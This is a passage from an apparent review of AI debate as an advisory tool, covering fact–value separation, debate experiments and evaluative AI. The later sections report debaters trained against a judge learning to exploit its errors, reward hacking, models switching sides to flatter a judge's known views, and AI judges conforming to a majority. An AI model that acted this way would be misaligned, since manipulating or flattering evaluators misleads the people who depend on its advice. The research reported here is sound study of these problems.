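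Cranor's *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions* (1993) is more pessimistic, at least about toxic substances. Evidence that a chemical causes cancer often comes from animals, and scientists must estimate from it what low doses do to people. They must also decide how much a negative study counts against a positive one, and which statistical standard a study must meet. If opposing scientists reported only what they agreed on, they might be left with the number of tumors in each group of animals, and they might disagree even about that. Tumor counts contain few value judgments, but a legislator can learn almost nothing from them about whether the chemical is dangerous. Cranor argues that once scientists go far enough beyond the raw data to be useful, they have to make choices that the data don't settle.

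Cranor also argues that science has its own burden of proof. Researchers mainly try to avoid false positives, because a false discovery misleads everyone who builds on it. By convention, they usually call a result significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. He thinks this is roughly as demanding as proof beyond a reasonable doubt in a criminal trial. Public health officials worry more about false negatives, which can leave a dangerous substance on sale. Mazur and colleagues make a similar point about a study of radiation and cancer. If the figure were 6%, the study would fail the test even though it clearly suggested that radiation was the cause.

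A science court could therefore say, correctly by research standards, that nobody can yet conclude that a chemical causes cancer in humans. Many laws let companies sell a chemical until a regulator shows that it is dangerous, so the finding would help the manufacturer. The public might also take it to mean that the chemical is safe. Cranor would rather have people debate the data, the standard of evidence and the policy together, and be skeptical of all three.

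### The Denver bullets

A dispute in Denver ended better. In 1974 the city's police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets, which they said too often failed to stop an attacker, with hollow-point ones, which flatten on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that hollow-point bullets were a version of the outlawed "dum-dum" and would cause much worse injuries. A proposed law, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned them.

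The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman helped the city resolve the dispute and described the case in the journal *Science* in 1976. Both sides had been asking ballistics experts which bullet was best. Hammond and Adelman thought this was the wrong question for an expert. Answering it requires deciding how much extra injury to a suspect is acceptable for a given gain in officers' safety, and knowing about ballistics doesn't qualify a person to decide that.

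Hammond and Adelman split the question in two. Technical experts rated 80 bullets on how well each would stop a person from shooting back, how severe an injury it would cause, and how much it would threaten bystanders. Separately, officials and representatives of the public judged how acceptable hypothetical bullets would be, knowing only how each one scored on these three effects. Hammond and Adelman used these judgments to work out statistically how much weight each person gave to each effect. People's weights differed, so the researchers gave the three effects equal weight in a weighted sum of the experts' ratings, like the one in the flood-plan table.

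The procedure identified a bullet that would stop people more effectively than the one the police were using, and was also less likely to cause severe injury or threaten bystanders. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it. The public argument had been about how much injury to accept in exchange for stopping power, but the city could have more stopping power with less injury.

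Part of the success came from the options available. The old bullet was a dominated option, so any set of positive weights would have favored replacing it with the new one. The weights mattered for choosing among the better bullets, and equal weights can still favor some effects over others. If the experts had rated injury from 0 to 10 and the other effects from 0 to 100, equal weights would have made injury count about a tenth as much as each of the others. The procedure also depended on everyone accepting the three effects as the relevant ones. It did not address concerns about how often the police fired, or at whom.

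Denver is also a single case, reported by the people who designed the method. Hammond and two colleagues later described four examples in *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*. They argue that people who don't use explicit methods for handling uncertainty mix fact with value, which wastes knowledge and causes needless disputes.

### How much evidence is enough?

Philosophers have debated this separation more generally. *Fact and Value*, by Dupré, begins with the common view that science deals only in facts, and that values enter only when people decide how to apply them. Richard Rudner attacked this view in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, he argued, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner would demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of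 a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk.

A small calculation shows how it works. Let p be the probability that a chemical is harmful, M the cost of missing the harm if it is real, and B the cost of restricting a harmless chemical. Treating the chemical as harmful has the lower expected cost when

pM > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B/(M + B)

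Suppose the evidence implies that p, the probability that the chemical is harmful, is 30%. An agency that thinks missing the harm would be nine times as bad as a needless restriction has a threshold of 10%, so it should treat the chemical as harmful. An agency that thinks the two mistakes are equally bad has a threshold of 50%, so it should not, even though both agencies agree about the evidence. A scientist who tells them only that the chemical is "harmful" or "not shown to be harmful" has chosen a threshold for them.

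Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that a hypothesis has a 30% probability, for instance, and each agency can decide how bad a mistake would be for its own purposes. He added that scientists couldn't choose the right threshold for accepting a hypothesis, because many people use the same finding for different purposes. Someone might give the same vaccine to children or to animals, for example, and a mistake would be worse with children. An advisory debate divides the work in essentially the way Jeffrey proposed.

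Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports 30% has accepted the hypothesis that 30% is the right number, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that being 30% confident in something doesn't require accepting a further claim about one's confidence. He seems to be right, but an adviser's probabilities usually come from data and models, and people have to make choices to produce them.

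The philosopher Heather Douglas concentrates on these earlier choices. Many philosophers already accepted that social and ethical values affect which projects scientists pursue and what they may do to human subjects. She argues that scientists also need these values when they choose a method, characterize their data and interpret the results. In her best-known example, several groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and reported different numbers of tumors. Some slides were borderline. Calling a borderline growth a tumor risks a false alarm, and calling it harmless risks missing a danger. The pathologists make many such decisions before anyone calculates p, and the final figure doesn't show how they made them.

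In principle, Jeffrey's scientist could report a probability for every slide and use those probabilities throughout the analysis, but human pathologists rarely have the time. An AI system might be able to do this for the slides, but it would still have to choose a model of how doses in rats relate to doses in people, and there is no obvious way to assign probabilities to models nobody has thought of.

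*The Myth of Objective Scientists*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of Douglas's work, objects that her view would let political considerations dictate how scientists interpret evidence. A scientist who thinks an action is worth taking could read the evidence in a way that supports it. Douglas does allow values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but she doesn't allow them to count as evidence. For example, a pathologist may lower the bar for calling something a tumor because a missed tumor would be worse than a false alarm, but may not report a tumor because a ban would be welcome. A reader who sees only the final count can't tell which of these happened, which is a good reason to give debaters access to the slides and to include in the briefing how the answer would change if the borderline slides were classified the other way.

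### Where value choices enter an AI briefing

Suppose a health agency asks two AI debaters to compare rules for a pesticide. The debaters have to settle at least four things before they can fill in a table of consequences.

Whoever lays out the options must first choose which consequences to count. Lippard (2010), in *Politics and science in risk assessment*, notes that people can measure health by deaths, injuries, disease or quality of life. For example, one rule might prevent 40 deaths among people who would then live another 10 years, while another might prevent 15 deaths among people who would then live another 60. The first rule would save more lives, but the second would save more years of life, 900 compared with 400. Reporting only one of these measures in a briefing could therefore largely determine which rule people choose.

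The time period matters too. Suppose one rule prevents 100 cancers now and another prevents 300 cancers in 50 years. If the debaters count future cases equally, the second rule is three times as good. If they discount the future by 3% a year, as economists often do with money, the 300 later cases count as only about 68, and the first rule is better. The debaters could also favor the first rule without mentioning a discount rate, by ending their forecast after 30 years and so leaving out the later cases.

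Someone also has to decide whose health counts and how to add it up. A one-in-a-million risk to 50 million shoppers produces 50 expected cases, and so does a one-in-a-hundred risk to 5,000 farm workers who spray the pesticide. A total hides this difference, which many people would think matters. Lippard also mentions weighing future generations against present ones and comparing humans with nonhumans.

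Finally, someone has to decide when a factual dispute is settled. If a judge accepts claims as fact only at 95% confidence, a 30% chance of serious harm may end up under "not established", which would be Cranor's problem again. The courts suggest a partial solution. Field points out that American law depends on separating questions of fact from other questions, and Cranor describes how the law sets different burdens of proof for different kinds of case. The same evidence of insanity can acquit a defendant in one place but not in another, depending on who has to prove what. Jurors don't invent the burden during the trial, and the principal could likewise set the standard of proof before the debate starts, with a lower one for dangers that would be hard to reverse. The briefing should still give the probabilities, since the principal may want to change the standard after seeing what it excludes.

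Martin proposes a similar rule for assumptions inside a model. When modelers must pick a value for a variable without knowing the true one, he regards their choice as a policy decision about how to proceed without that knowledge. He would require them to label the assumption and say how it affects the certainty of the answer.

The debaters can't show every combination. Three measures of health, three periods, three ways of counting people and two standards of proof already make 54 versions of the table. They could calculate all 54 and mention only the choices that change which rule comes out best. This is much more practical for an AI system than it was for a committee of scientists in 1976, and it helps a lot when most of the choices make no difference, which may often be the case. But somebody still picks the alternatives to try, and if no debater counts farm workers as a separate group,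 the results won't show that they matter.

Lippard writes that the process sometimes stalls because scientists want policymakers to answer the value questions before the risk assessment starts, while the policymakers insist on seeing the facts first. AI debaters could produce a first briefing based on provisional assumptions, let the agency change them, and run the analysis again the same afternoon. The agency could then answer specific questions, such as whether to count cancers beyond the year 2060, with some idea of how the answer would change the results.

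### Words that describe and judge at once

Labeling assumptions works best when the value judgment is a number or a setting that somebody can change. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argues that values are also present in ordinary descriptive words. His main example is "cruel". A parent who says that a child's teacher is very cruel is criticizing the teacher and doesn't need to add that cruelty is bad. But a historian can also write that a king's cruelty provoked rebellions, using the word in a description that may be true or false and that explains what happened. Putnam says that fact and value are entangled in such words.

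Putnam thinks "cruel" can't be split into a factual part, such as "causes great suffering", and an expression of disapproval. Surgeons before anesthesia caused terrible pain but were not cruel. Someone can also be cruel without causing any obvious pain, for instance by deliberately leading a talented young person to waste their gifts. To apply the word correctly to new cases, people need to understand the evaluative point of view behind it, even if they don't share it.

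Briefings often contain words that both describe and judge. A debater may call a neighborhood "blighted", a medicine "safe", a patient "neglected" or a worker "exploited", and an opponent may attack the claim as though it were purely factual. Suppose a prison service asks whether its use of solitary confinement is cruel. The debaters could replace the word with the number of hours that prisoners spend alone, the rate of self-harm and what former prisoners report. This helps because the service can check this evidence, and people who disagree about the word may agree about the evidence. But the debaters chose this evidence, rather than the cost of the cells, because they already had some idea of what makes confinement cruel. A principal who saw only the evidence might also fail to notice that cruelty was the issue. It seems best to give both the word and the evidence, and to note who uses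 the word and on what grounds.

Putnam accepts that distinguishing facts from values is useful for some purposes, but he rejects a sharp dichotomy that would sort every statement into one class or the other. This is compatible with Mazur's experience that people can usually isolate a factual question well enough to investigate it. It is therefore more useful to ask when that separation is good enough for the decision at hand.

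### Which decisions separate well

Facts and values were easier to separate in the choice of a bullet because the parties could agree on a short list of effects and describe them without contested moral concepts. Experts could also test the options. The National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice's *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition* describes a study, approved by the institute in 1973, in which an Army laboratory examined the effects of police bullets using a model of how they incapacitate people. Many everyday decisions for an AI adviser are similar, such as choosing a supplier, a bus route or a heating system. The adviser can predict the consequences fairly well, and small differences in the standard of proof seldom change its predictions.

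Cranor lists the features that made toxic substances a difficult case. The facts are very uncertain and at the frontier of knowledge, and policy considerations affect how scientists interpret them. Mistakes have different consequences from mistakes in ordinary research, and scientists' usual caution favors one side of the political argument. The speed of the decision also matters, because waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. Long-term climate policy and the approval of new technologies have most of these features. In such cases, debaters can still separate much of the factual part from the value part, but the principal has to make value choices throughout the analysis. If a briefing presents all of those choices at the end, whoever wrote it will already have made several of them.

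Facts and values are hardest to separate when people disagree about who or what has interests. In a dispute about research on human embryos, for example, one side thinks an embryo has interests of its own and the other thinks it doesn't. Debaters could still predict how many patients a treatment would help and how many embryos the research would use. But they couldn't say how many individuals the research would harm without taking a side, and learning more about embryos might not resolve the disagreement. The briefing could give the count under each view and mark the disagreement as one for the principal to settle. A similar problem arises for animals and future people.

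## Are the considerations that AI debaters produce accurate, complete and balanced?

Separating facts from values doesn't help a principal much if the debaters get the facts wrong, miss something important or favor one option. Most experiments on AI debate measure whether a judge picks the right answer after reading the arguments. This is only indirect evidence about the quality of the arguments, because a judge can reach the right answer despite several false claims, or the wrong one after an accurate debate. But the experiments do show how well people tell good arguments from bad ones, and anyone who reads a briefing has to do something similar.

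### Debates about a hidden text

Early studies of debate, which Elasky and colleagues review, often used questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates written by people did not help others answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues, who also used mainly human debaters, found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, the usual comparison condition, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that debates between strong models also help weaker judges, and that judges do better when the debaters are more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues then tried tasks with no hidden text, such as mathematics and coding. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer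 alone.

The hidden text may explain much of the difference. A debater who quotes the decisive sentence does some of the judge's reading, which is useful but doesn't show that the judge can evaluate an argument. That would help a town council that hasn't opened the engineers' report, but a council that has read everything and still can't tell which rainfall forecast to trust needs help evaluating the arguments. Later experiments had no hidden text and recorded what the judges believed beforehand, so researchers could see whether a debate changed their minds and in which direction.

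### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Participants chose a statement, read the debate and chose again.

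The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. The main result comes from 92 people who each read one debate. Before reading, 41.3% chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. Nineteen people moved from the false statement to the true one, and four moved the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 people switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 among people who questioned a consultant, and from 58 to 68 among those who read a debate.

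The final scores are less striking than the contrast in who changed their minds. Judges who had read a debate did only moderately better than the 50% expected from guessing. With groups of this size, luck could also explain the gap between 57.6% and 48.8%. Debate helped misinformed people the most. Among those who started with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, but more than half still chose the false statement after reading a debate in which one side told them the truth.

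The difficulty came partly from the rules, which made each debater keep to its assigned side. In the supersonic debate, one debater described the Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976, and in the same round the other wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Someone who knew nothing about the Concorde had to decide which confident debater was making things up. An advisory debate could avoid some of this by letting debaters concede points, since defending a falsehood doesn't improve a briefing.

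Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate on one question helped people answer a different question on the same topic. Of 89 people, 58.4% answered the second question correctly after the debate, compared with 50.6% on the first question before it, a difference that could be due to chance. Higher confidence after a debate was associated with higher accuracy. Among participants who had read a debate on the same question they were answering, about 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more.

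### Panels of judges

The best result came from combining judges. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the person's confidence, the figures were 45.8% before and 65.3% after. Weighting therefore added two correct groups out of 72 to the result after the debate.

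Some of the large improvement follows from how voting works. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p)

If three people judge a claim independently and each has a 45% chance of being right, their majority vote is right about 43% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, the majority is right about 65% of the time. Voting therefore makes groups less accurate than their members when the members are usually wrong, and more accurate when they are usually right. If a debate moves individuals from just below 50% accuracy to just above it, groups will seem to improve more than individuals did. A council could benefit from this effect when it checks a factual claim, as long as its members judge separately. Even then, they are not fully independent, because one misleading argument can fool all of them.

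Discussing the question after the debate did not clearly improve accuracy. In groups that talked for a few minutes, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Among people who discussed it with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

### People who already have a view

Unlike mirror molecules, COVID-19 is a subject many people have strong feelings about. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 skeptics to judge claims such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued for three rounds with access to reference sources, and the judges could ask them questions.

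Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Mainstream judges and skeptics were similarly accurate after debates, at 71.1% and 69.0%, but differed more after consultancies. Skeptics' accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy. That is 4.7 percentage points below their accuracy after debates, a gap that could be due to chance. Mainstream judges' accuracy fell to about 56% with consultancy, 15 points below their accuracy after debates.

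The consultant argued for the false answer about half the time. Among judges who started with the right answer and heard the consultant argue against it, only 49% still had the right answer at the end. This is a strong reason not to rely on one adviser that may be wrong. But arguing for the false answer so often also makes consultancy look worse than ordinary advice, because few people would keep an adviser that was wrong half the time.

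Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough correction. Judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth, and in about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If those rates held and the consultant argued for the truth a fraction c of the time, judges would be right in

0.84c + 0.37(1 − c)

of sessions. This passes debate's 70% once c is above roughly 0.7. So a single adviser that was right 90% of the time would have served these judges better than a debate in which one side was always wrong. Debate is more useful when the principal has little idea how far to trust the adviser. For routine facts that models rarely get wrong, staging a debate may give a false claim more attention than it deserves.

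Debate also left people with more realistic confidence than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after a consultancy.

In a second study, Rahman and colleagues replaced the people with AI judges that imitated their backgrounds and beliefs. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debates. The researchers tested claims about climate change only with AI judges, so the evidence about people with opposed beliefs comes entirely from claims about COVID-19.

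### When an AI settles the factual disputes

The results are less encouraging for AI judges, which a town might use to settle some of its twelve factual debates. Carro and colleagues' 2026 study includes more than 75,000 decisions by AI models. When the models were assigned no beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models could probably answer most of the questions correctly without a debate, so reading one could improve their accuracy only a little and could also reduce it.

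To mimic the human judges, the researchers then instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about each general topic. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but made little difference to three other commercial models. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief. The paper's title, which says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, is a little too broad, because some of them did.

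AI judges on panels tended to conform. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. The lone dissenter gave way in 54% of cases, while members of the majority changed their answers in only 5%. When the panel did not have to agree, dissenters who were right gave way more often than those who were wrong. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models and personas. A town that wants a second opinion should therefore ask a different model.

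Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for some of the mixed results. In their format, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agrees or disagrees. The critic chooses its position, so neither model has to argue against its own assessment. A weaker model then judges the solution. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognizes correct solutions and how well it recognizes incorrect ones. Scores were 7 to 16 percentage points higher than with consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, and no higher for the other two.

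In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge summarized its objection without testing it. One of these judges checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of the transcripts the researchers reviewed without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those with one. The critic's presence seems to have made the judge less careful. A council member might also become less careful, assuming that the debaters have already caught each other's mistakes.

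Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals changed almost nothing. If this also holds for briefings, a town could have one debater write each factual section and another criticize it once, and save longer exchanges for claims still in dispute. This is more a reasonable guess than an established rule, because the study tested only five pairs of models, all on problems with checkable answers.

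### Learning what the judge gets wrong

Carro, Rahman, Elasky and their colleagues all used AI debaters that were not trained specifically to win debates. Training could change the results, because a debater rewarded by a judge can learn which false arguments that judge accepts. Carro and colleagues mention recent work by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on mathematics problems before a weaker AI judge. Accuracy went up, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors. Voudouris and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors are especially dangerous, because debaters can reliably exploit a judge who always trusts precise-looking numbers, but not one who is occasionally careless. They suggest that a jury whose members make different mistakes would be harder to exploit.

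Training through debate may still be better than the alternatives. Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that it led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns its reward without doing what its developers wanted. An advisory debate doesn't use the principal's decision as a reward, but if developers previously trained the debaters to win over judges, the debaters may still argue that way when advising on a town's flood plan.

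### Debaters who know their audience

For questions with no agreed answer, researchers can't score accuracy, so they measure what the debaters argue, who wins and how often a model stays neutral. Carro and colleagues (2025) started with 300 moral dilemmas and opinion questions. They asked OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for their views several times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions that each model answered consistently.

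These models often took the side that the judge seemed likely to favor. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might read that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilantes. All four models switched sides much more often after such a description than when they knew nothing about the judge (p < 0.0001). Having an opponent did not reliably prevent this. The two OpenAI models switched more often in debates, but Claude and Gemini switched more often when they argued alone.

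The models had been instructed to convince the judge, so switching was a sensible way to do that, and it doesn't prove that models flatter people by default. It does suggest withholding the judge's views from the debaters in advisory debates. When the models had no description of the judge, they rarely abandoned their own views, and in the 2026 study Carro and colleagues kept the judges' beliefs from the debaters. A council can tell its debaters that it cares about safety, savings and community continuity without telling them that most of its members already favor the wall. This is harder with an assistant that already knows a person's opinions from years of working with them.

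### Order and skill

The 2025 study also compared two ways of taking turns. In a sequential debate, the second speaker in each round sees what the first has just said, while in a simultaneous debate both write without seeing the other's latest argument. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, and each model spoke second in half of them, so an unbiased judge should have picked the second speaker about 145 times. In five of the six pairs, the judge, a smaller AI model, picked the second speaker far more often than chance would explain.

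This counts against the suggestion that the town's debaters present their plans in turn and swap the order for the next plan. Swapping evens out the advantage over many plans, but each plan's section would still favor whoever spoke last. Simultaneous turns are safer, and Carro and colleagues used them in 2026. The economic models that recommend taking turns are about getting advocates to search for evidence, so a town could have its debaters investigate one after the other and then write their arguments at the same time.

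The debaters' skill also affected the results. In simultaneous debates, o3 had a win rate of 69% against GPT-4o, 61% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though each model argued both sides of every question. If a town assigned its plans to debaters of different strength, the stronger debater's plan could look better than it was. Using two copies of the same model removes this imbalance, but the copies may share blind spots.

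### Sincere arguments and polished ones

The models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But another AI model, GPT-5, compared arguments from the same debater without being told which ones matched the debater's beliefs, and it preferred the insincere ones, rating them clearer, more relevant and better supported (p < 0.0001 for each). The insincere arguments also attacked the opponent slightly more often.

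Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one rejects takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people. There may be a simpler explanation, since some of the dilemmas were easy, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. A model arguing against bribery needs only a few obvious points and will usually win, while a model arguing for it has to work harder and will probably still lose. The debaters and the debate's judge may also have learned similar moral views in training, in which case a sincere argument would be one that the judge already agreed with.

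The quality of the writing is a poor guide for a principal judging the options. A council member who reads well-organized cases for two flood plans may conclude that the plans are about equally good, when one plan is weaker and its debater put more work into the case.

### Neutral until asked for a verdict

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. They tested five models in several roles. In one, a model answered directly and could call the question debatable. In two others, it could declare a tie, either when comparing two written answers or when judging a debate between two copies of itself. The table gives the share of neutral results on 100 controversial public questions, such as whether a law protecting young immigrants from deportation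 is good for America.

| Model | Answering directly | Comparing two written answers | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | under 1% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | under 1% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 38% |

All five models were neutral almost every time they answered directly, but took sides much more often as judges. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that debate does not preserve neutrality. However, on these questions every model declared more ties after a debate than when it compared two written answers. This suggests that asking the models to compare answers caused most of the loss of neutrality and that debate reversed a little of it, though the instructions for answering and judging also differed in other ways. On some other kinds of question, such as those about etiquette in different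 countries, Llama 3.1 8B was neutral more often after a debate than when it answered directly.

Radharapu and colleagues also tried different debaters with the same judge, and the share of ties hardly changed. This fits the 2025 finding that a judge tends to pick the same side of a question whoever is arguing. Both results support leaving out the verdict on questions of values, since an AI judge would mostly add its own opinion.

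Neutrality in this sense is a limited kind of balance. A model that replies "debatable" has named no considerations, and treating a strong case and a weak one as equal is a mistake. Without a neutral option, GPT-4o usually picked a side even when answering directly, so some of the neutrality came from the wording of the question. The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

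### A wide range of values, thinly spread

In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the range of considerations a debate covers. They took 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions and had five AI systems debate the same topics in the same format. They used an AI model to label each argument with the values it appealed to, from a standard list of ten that includes security, tradition, achievement and universalism (equality, justice and the welfare of everyone).

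The human debates appealed to 4.9 of the ten values on average, and the AI debates to between 5.4 and 5.6. About two of the three most prominent values in a human debate were also prominent in the AI debate on the same topic. Roughly a quarter of the model's value labels did not match the human annotators' labels, but the same model labeled both kinds of debate.

The larger difference was within single turns. Li and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly each turn spread its appeals across values. The human average is equivalent to dividing a turn equally among about 3.5 values, and the AI averages to dividing it among 4.3 to 4.7. On the motion that love is a necessity for humanity, the human debaters kept returning to care for others and the welfare of everyone, while the AI also brought in pleasure, achievement, security and independence. When 120 members of university debate teams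 compared debates without knowing who had produced them, they chose the human one as more focused in 74% of comparisons. They rated the AI debates at least about as clear as the human ones.

Breadth is more valuable in a briefing than in a competition, where a narrow focus helps a team win, so it is reassuring that AI debaters don't reduce every topic to one or two values. But a paragraph that mentions safety, tradition and fairness together makes it harder to see which fact supports which value. The town's briefing would be easier to use if the debaters discussed one value at a time.

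### How to test for completeness

None of these experiments measures whether a set of considerations is complete. When a judge chooses between two statements, one fact can decide the answer, and nobody counts what the debaters left out. Li and colleagues count the types of value that a debate appeals to, but a debate about flood plans could appeal to all ten types without mentioning that the buyout would force out renters.

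Researchers could test completeness by writing a file of reports about an invented town, with 20 considerations scattered through it, and counting how many appear in the briefing after the debaters read the file. They could compare the result with that of a single adviser given the same file, word limit and amount of computing. They should also count false and trivial points, because otherwise a debater could score well by listing everything.

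The planted considerations should be of different kinds. Ten might help one plan against another, such as a hidden cost of the wall. The other ten might damage every plan equally, like an outdated rainfall model, or concern people the council didn't mention, like the renters. The economic models of advocacy predict that opposed debaters will be good at finding the first kind but may ignore the second. Suppose the debaters found nine of the first ten and three of the second, while the single adviser found seven and six. Their totals would be almost the same, 12 and 13, but the town would learn from the breakdown that it needs someone to look for problems that all the plans share.

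In a variation that tests the debate about the briefing itself, researchers would delete one important consideration from a thorough briefing written by experts and see whether the critic detects the omission. They would also give the critic some intact briefings to check that it doesn't always report an omission.

Both methods only cover considerations that the researchers thought of. To estimate how many others there are, they could borrow a method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake. If one debate raises n₁ considerations, a second and independent debate raises n₂, and m of them appear in both, then the total is roughly

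n₁n₂ / m

If two debates raise 24 and 20 considerations, with 16 in common, the estimated total is 24 × 20 / 16 = 30. Together the debates raised 28, so about two are probably missing. The estimate will be too low if both debates tend to miss the same considerations, which is likely when they use copies of the same model. Using a different model for the second debate, or asking a group of residents to make the second list, would give a more accurate estimate.

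Real decisions that went wrong would be a harder test. If a town built a wall and later discovered a problem that no adviser had raised, researchers could give AI debaters the original documents and see whether they identify the problem. The decision would have to be recent enough that its outcome isn't in the models' training data, because otherwise the debaters might repeat the outcome from that data instead of working it out from the documents.

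## Do people decide better when an AI gives both sides and no recommendation?

Even an accurate and complete briefing is useful only if it helps the principal decide. Nobody has tested whether a full advisory debate does this, but researchers have built and tested something close to it, called evaluative AI. A single system, rather than opposed debaters, gives the evidence for and against each option without recommending any, and a person chooses. That person receives much the same material as the council in the flood-plan example.

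### Bluster and Prudence

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) introduces the idea with two imaginary friends. Bluster always says what the right decision is, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you bring up. Most AI decision tools work like Bluster, but when Miller described the two friends to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster.

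Miller has two objections to tools that recommend an option. The first is that once people have seen a recommendation, they tend to look for evidence about that option and neglect the others. Some also accept or reject the recommendation because it came from a machine. The second objection is that people lose control, because the recommendation determines which option is discussed. A doctor who doubts the AI's diagnosis can ask why it rejected another one, but will get only the arguments against that alternative, even if there are also good arguments for it.

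Research on expert decision makers finds that they often use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely options, then look for evidence for and against each one. This suggests that tools could help more by supporting the second stage, as Miller proposes. The approach is meant for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, such as flood planning, where a person is accountable and has time to think. It isn't meant for tasks like checking thousands of card payments for fraud.

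The audience's preference for Prudence is weak evidence that the approach works, since people don't always like what helps them. Miller cites experiments with designs that make people think harder, such as having them answer before they see the AI's recommendation. People followed wrong advice slightly less often, but their overall performance did not improve significantly, and they liked these designs least. In dermatology, MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that people deferred more to an AI when they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis.

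### The weight of evidence

An evaluative tool needs some way to say how strongly a piece of evidence supports an option. One method, the weight of evidence, compares how likely the evidence e would be if a hypothesis h were true with how likely it would be if h were false:

woe(h : e) = ln [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis h and a negative weight counts against it. Because weights are logarithms, they can be added, as long as the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when h is true and when it is false. The total is then the change in the log-odds of h.

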